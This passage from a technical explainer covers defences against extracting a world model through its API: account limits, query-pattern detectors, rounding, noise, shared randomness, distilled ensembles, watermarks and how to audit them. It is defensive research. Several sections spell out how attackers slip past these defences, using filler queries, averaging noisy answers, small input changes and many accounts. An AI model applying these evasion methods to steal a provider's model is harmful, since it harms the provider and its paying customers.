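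The limit also has to allow for extra accounts. If a copy takes E hours, each account may use L hours and opening another account costs c dollars, then the attacker needs E/L accounts and has to spend

(E/L) × c

on opening them. With E at 40 hours, L at 10 hours and c at $50, that is four accounts and $200, which would deter nobody. If L is 10 minutes, the attacker needs 240 accounts and $12,000.

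Unapproved accounts could be allowed ten minutes, which is enough for a newcomer to try 30 rollouts of 20 seconds. The $50 could be a deposit towards later use. An honest customer who stays would lose nothing, while the attacker would spend $12,000 on deposits to get rollouts worth $2,880 at Oasis 3's price. That would be a useful obstacle to a small competitor but not to a large company.

Customers who need more than 10 minutes would have to identify themselves, explain what they are building and sign a contract that states what they may train on the rollouts. They could start with the 10-hour limit, which allows one full test of a policy and most of a second. A firm that tests a new policy every week needs about 290 hours a year, so the provider would have to raise the limit for its most valuable customers to more than seven times the data needed to train an unacceptable copy. At that level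 the budget can no longer prevent extraction, and the provider has to rely on the contract and on making each answer less useful for training a copy.

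## Detecting extraction and reducing what each answer reveals

Query volume alone can't separate attackers from heavy users, so a provider can also examine what customers ask for. It can also change its answers to make them less useful as training data. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on a world model behind an API. Researchers built the detectors below for image classifiers and language models, and tested the altered answers on those models and on image generators. The closest experiment tested a watermark for robot policies.

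### Scoring many queries together

A single request rarely reveals an attacker, because a photograph of a workbench and a command to close the gripper look the same whoever sends them. Detectors therefore score a customer's queries as a group. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described an early detector for image classifiers in *PRADA* (2018). For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that received the same label. With honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The attacks of the time altered natural pictures by fixed amounts, which produced spikes at particular distances. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances differ too much from a bell curve.

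On handwritten digits, the detector caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. On road signs, the threshold that caught every attack also set off many false alarms on simulated honest driving, in which a car photographs one sign 30 times as it approaches, then moves on to another. Pictures of the same sign were close together and pictures of different signs were far apart, so the distances between pictures didn't form a bell curve, just as they don't in an attack. A robotics customer's requests would probably look similar, because a planner sends one starting image with many slightly different actions before moving to the next.

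An attacker can hide from PRADA by adding filler queries. In one attack on the digits, hiding 1,600 useful queries took about 14,300 fillers. At the same ratio, an attacker buying 40 hours of useful driving from Oasis 3 for $2,880 would have to spend about $26,000 more on filler. The attacker may not need filler at all, because *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA does poorly against attackers who send natural pictures from another dataset.

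Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, adapted the idea to language-model traffic. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries, X, with a batch of past honest queries, Y, by calculating

MMD² = s(X, X) + s(Y, Y) − 2 s(X, Y)

where s is the average similarity between queries drawn from the two batches, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The result is near zero if the batches are alike. The detector averages it over 20 honest batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 95 per cent of the scores that honest batches get when compared with each other. The provider therefore needs a record of honest traffic but no examples of attacks.

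Liu, Guo and Dong tested 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. The detector flagged every window containing only attack queries and 0.3 per cent of honest windows. It flagged 93.7 per cent of windows when a tenth of the queries were attacks, and 59.0 per cent when a twentieth were. PRADA, run on the same kind of text in its original form, did no better than chance, flagging 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers.

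Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent can produce more false alarms than real ones. If a provider checks 10,000 windows of traffic a day, and attack queries make up a tenth of the traffic in ten of them, the detector would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 30 others. Detection may also have been easier in the test than it would be in real traffic. In one pairing, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text and the legitimate queries from film reviews, so the detector may partly have been picking up the difference in subject.

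For that pairing, Liu, Guo and Dong also tried attack queries chosen to resemble honest ones. Detection at a twentieth of the window fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76 to 67 per cent. A patient attacker can also get attack queries into the provider's record of honest traffic. When they made up 5 per cent of that record, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows.

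### Signals in rollout traffic

A provider could run the same comparison on starting scenes and action sequences. It could also look for patterns specific to rollouts, although legitimate use can produce each of these patterns too.

| Pattern | Why an attacker produces it | Why an honest customer does |
|---|---|---|
| Actions cover the whole range evenly | To learn what every motor does | A new policy explores before it has learned anything |
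| Many branches from one saved state | To compare actions from the same moment | A planner is choosing its next move |
| One request repeated hundreds of times | To measure a probability | A safety engineer is measuring the same probability |
| Requests cluster where a grasp barely succeeds | To locate the boundary | A tester is looking for a policy's weak points |
| Starting clips that look generated | To correct the copy's drift | A customer is extending an earlier rollout |

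Honest policy training is the hardest case because it can produce several of these patterns at once. The policy begins with nearly random actions, its planner branches repeatedly, and its engineers add unfamiliar scenes to make it more robust. Training may look different from extraction later, because an improving policy should concentrate on a few useful movements while an attacker who wants a complete copy keeps trying everything. But an attacker who only wants to copy grasps will also concentrate on grasps, and a firm that trains a new policy every week will return to random actions each time. Nobody seems to have measured how well this difference separates training from extraction.

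Window size is another problem, because shorter windows allow a faster response but miss more attacks. On five of the language-model pairings, with attack queries making up a twentieth of the traffic, windows of 100 queries caught 1.2 per cent of the attacks and windows of 1,500 caught 74.4 per cent. But at 20 seconds each, 1,500 rollouts come to 8.3 hours of video, about a fifth of the 40 hours that produced an unacceptable copy in the earlier example, and a provider that waits for a full window lets the attacker collect that much first. If accounts are limited to ten minutes of video, each can request only 30 such rollouts. The provider would then have to pool 50 accounts to fill a window, and an alarm wouldn't show which of them to investigate.

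Asking the customer questions is therefore a better response to an alarm than closing the account. For example, if a customer signed a contract to test one grasping policy but is exercising every motor evenly, the provider can ask why.

### Withholding and rounding outputs

The simplest way to reveal less is to withhold features that make copying easier, such as hidden states, value estimates and control of the random seed. But training a policy on hidden states takes less computing than training it on video, value estimates let a planner stop a simulation early, and a fixed seed lets an engineer reproduce a failure. A provider could reserve these features for approved customers. It should restrict hidden states first, since many robotics customers need only video and rewards.

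Rounding harms honest customers less but is easier to get around. The cart from the earlier example keeps 0.9 of its speed at each step. From a speed of 1.8 it slows to 1.62, and an API that rounds to one decimal place returns 1.6. The attacker divides 1.6 by 1.8 and gets 0.889. If they start at 18 instead, the API returns 16.2 and they get exactly 0.9. The error in the estimate is at most 0.05 divided by the starting speed, so a fast start makes it negligible. An attacker who can't choose the speed can average the estimates from many different starts, because rounding raises the result about as often as it lowers it.

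Rounding works better against attacks that need very precise outputs, such as the one by Jagielski and colleagues that calculates a network's weights from 64-bit numbers. A robot can't use more precision than its sensors and motors have, so a provider can remove the extra digits with almost no effect on customers.

### Adding noise

Suppose the API adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reward it returns. If it draws new noise for each call, an attacker can send the same request n times and average the results, which reduces the noise to 0.1/√n. With 100 calls, it falls to 0.01. At Oasis 3's price, 100 rollouts of 20 seconds each would cost $40. An attacker could easily afford that for one important measurement, but doing the same for every measurement in a dataset would multiply the dataset's cost by 100.

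The provider can defeat this averaging by computing the noise from the request and a secret key, so that identical requests always get the same noise. Averaging a hundred repeats then leaves the noise at 0.1. The attacker can then change the request slightly, perhaps by brightening one pixel of the starting image, to get different noise. The provider can respond by giving similar scenes the same noise.

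The noise also affects honest customers who use the API for planning. Suppose two plans have true rewards of 0.90 and 0.81. Noise of 0.1 on each puts them in the wrong order about 26 per cent of the time. The customer can find the better plan by running both repeatedly, but only if the noise is new each time.

Noise does more damage over long horizons because errors can accumulate. Suppose the API adds noise of 0.1 centimetres to each predicted position, and the next step starts from there. If nothing corrects the errors and they are independent, they partly cancel and typically reach 1 centimetre after 100 steps. If every step has the same error, the total is 10 centimetres, enough to miss the block. Giving similar scenes the same noise best resists averaging, but it also does the most damage to a long plan, because neighbouring steps of a rollout show similar scenes and would tend to get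 the same error.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider could choose how much noise to add to answers from classifiers and multiple-choice language models. Only accounts flagged by a detector receive noisy answers, so the provider can respond to a suspicious account without closing it. Caliber measures the typical gap between the model's top two scores, scales the noise to that gap, and uses a fitted curve to find the noise level that gives a chosen accuracy.

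Wang, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of an image classifier on its noisy scores. The table compares the accuracy of the answers a flagged customer receives with that of the copies.

| Accuracy the provider aims to keep | Accuracy of the answers | Accuracy of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7–61.0% |
| 95 per cent | 60.7% | 57.8–60.2% |
| 85 per cent | 54.3% | 54.2–56.3% |
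| 75 per cent | 47.2% | 49.3–51.5% |

At the strongest setting, a wrongly flagged customer loses 16.8 percentage points of accuracy, while the copies lose between 8.6 and 10.8. The copies end up more accurate than the answers they trained on, because training on thousands of noisy answers averages out part of the noise. When the attacker repeated each query 16 times and the noise was new each time, a copy's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 60.4 per cent, almost the same as without the defence. When the noise was fixed for each input, accuracy stayed at 50.3 per cent.

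The results for language models were better for the provider. When Caliber cut a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72.0 to 53.1 per cent, two of the three copies did slightly worse than they had before training on its answers. But a customer planning 100 steps ahead would also face errors that build up from step to step, which doesn't happen with questions that each need only one answer.

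### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* avoids degrading any single customer's answers. It sorts requests into groups with similar meanings and counts each account's requests in each group. The group and the count determine the random seed. Each account gets a different seed for each of its requests, so its answers vary as usual. Two accounts that each send their fifth request in the same group get the same seed and therefore similar answers, so an attacker with many accounts collects less variety than expected.

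The defence worked well on an image generator when the provider could match requests perfectly. The experiment spread a million queries over 50 accounts and scored the copy by how far its pictures differed statistically from real ones, with a lower score meaning a better copy. The score rose from 8.5 without the defence to 29.8 with it. When only 70 per cent of the randomness was shared and the system sorted only 70 per cent of requests correctly, the score was 9.2, barely higher than without the defence. In a language-model test, training raised a copy's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6 per cent to 73.4 per cent without the defence and to 62.7 per cent with it, so the attacker still got most of the benefit.

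For a world model, the effect would depend on how much of the outcome is due to chance. Suppose a grasp slips a fifth of the time, and 240 new accounts each request it once. With a shared seed, they would all see the same result, and the attacker would learn almost nothing about how often the grasp slips. One account that made all 240 requests would get a good estimate. But if a released block always falls, a single answer reveals that, whatever the seed.

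The defence could help an attacker. If the provider groups requests by starting scene, two accounts could send the same scene with different actions and get rollouts that share their chance events, which allows the comparison that the provider prevented by withholding seeds. Grouping by actions as well would make this harder, but an attacker could then avoid the shared randomness more easily by varying the actions. The protection also weakens when an attacker copies a broad range of behaviour, because the requests fall into many groups.

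### Serving a model that is harder to copy

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the served model with three distilled versions and averages their predictions. Each version is trained against a simulated attacker to match the original on ordinary images and to be difficult for the attacker's copy to imitate on altered ones. The three have different architectures because a copy tends to do worse when its architecture doesn't match the target's.

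Cheng and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, against attackers who generate their own query images. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best copy's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 40.7 per cent when the API returned probabilities. It fell less, from 84.7 to 71.0 per cent, when the API returned only labels. Honest users did not lose accuracy, since the three models together scored 95.5 per cent, compared with 94.9 for the original.

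Those are the best figures of any defence here, but they would be hard to reproduce with video. Every answer requires running three models, and averaging three predicted videos would blur any uncertain outcome. The attackers in that test had no real photographs, and they sent 20 million queries when the answers were probabilities or 8 million when they were labels. A rival robotics firm would have years of footage and a public video model to start from.

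### How the assumed attacker changes the result

Libon and colleagues examined a defence that changes a language model's word choices to make its answers less useful for training a copy. The defence looked effective in its original evaluation, where the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues let the attacker do things a real one easily could, such as clean up the answers, make more calls or use a slightly more permissive API. With some of these abilities, the attacker's copy recovered nearly all of its accuracy.

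The defence also made the model less accurate for honest users, who would ask again when an answer was wrong. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest that tests give the attacker at least as many repeats as an honest user would need. The same rule suits noisy rollouts. If a robotics firm must run each plan four times to get a reliable ranking, a test that allows the attacker only one run per plan will overstate the protection.

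### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output. It may help a provider prove where a copy's training data came from, though it doesn't prevent anyone from training the copy. Huang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme*, adjust the last layers of a video generator so that every video contains a signal, which they recovered with over 99 per cent accuracy. This can expose someone running stolen weights, because those weights include the adjusted layers. A new model trained on the videos wouldn't contain those layers, so the provider could identify it only if the model had learned to reproduce the signal.

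The evidence closest to world models suggests that a well-hidden watermark won't carry over to a model trained on the watermarked outputs. In *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid a secret key in the random numbers from which a robot policy generates its actions. They tested two models, one of them a world-action model, and with 16 rollouts could reliably recognise a service reselling either one. But when they trained a new policy on the watermarked actions, the test did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.51 for both models. A less hidden version gave the new policy a repeated pattern to learn, and raised the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.87.

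Some image watermarks carry over to models trained on watermarked pictures, a property that *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) calls radioactivity. *SERUM* (2026) reports training new image generators on watermarked pictures and detecting the watermark in 52 to 97 per cent of the pictures they produced, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked pictures. Even the lowest rate could be strong evidence of copying, because about 52 of 100 pictures from a copy would test positive, compared with about one from a model not trained on watermarked pictures.

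Nobody appears to have tested whether a watermark survives in a world model trained on rollouts. Earlier work cited in *BitMark* (2025) found that many watermarks disappear from diffusion models because training compresses each picture and adds noise to it, and both steps can erase a faint signal. Many video models are trained the same way. An attacker could also use software to track the block and the gripper, train a copy on their positions alone, and discard the pixels along with any watermark in them. A provider can test a copy only if it can see the copy's output, so a watermark wouldn't expose an attacker who used the copy privately to plan.

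### Testing a defence

An auditor should test a defence by training the best copy the attacker's budget allows, several times with the defence on and several times with it off. The attacker in the test should know how the defence works and be free to average answers, alter requests slightly, use several accounts and start from a public video model.

The same report should state how much the defense harms honest customers. If the defense alters answers, the auditor should run real planners and policy tests through the defended API at several horizons, because noise that is harmless at step 1 may ruin predictions at step 100. If the defense is a detector, the auditor should replay a month of honest policy training and count the false alarms. The auditor should also measure how good the attacker's copy was when the first alarm sounded.

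The following are hypothetical results from the robot-arm test described earlier, in which a copy has to choose a good plan from 500 starts.

| Condition | Good plans from the attacker's copy | Good plans for an honest customer using the API |
|---|---|---|
| No API access | 300 | – |
| API without the defence | 420 | 480 |
| API with the defence | 390 | 440 |

Access to the API gave the attacker 120 more good plans, and the defence reduced that gain to 90. The honest customer lost 40 good plans, more than the 30 the attacker lost. The auditor should then raise the attacker's budget until the copy gets back to 420 good plans. If that takes 80 hours of rollouts instead of 40, the defence has added $2,880 to the price of a copy at Oasis 3's rate, which is a small benefit for making every customer's plans worse.
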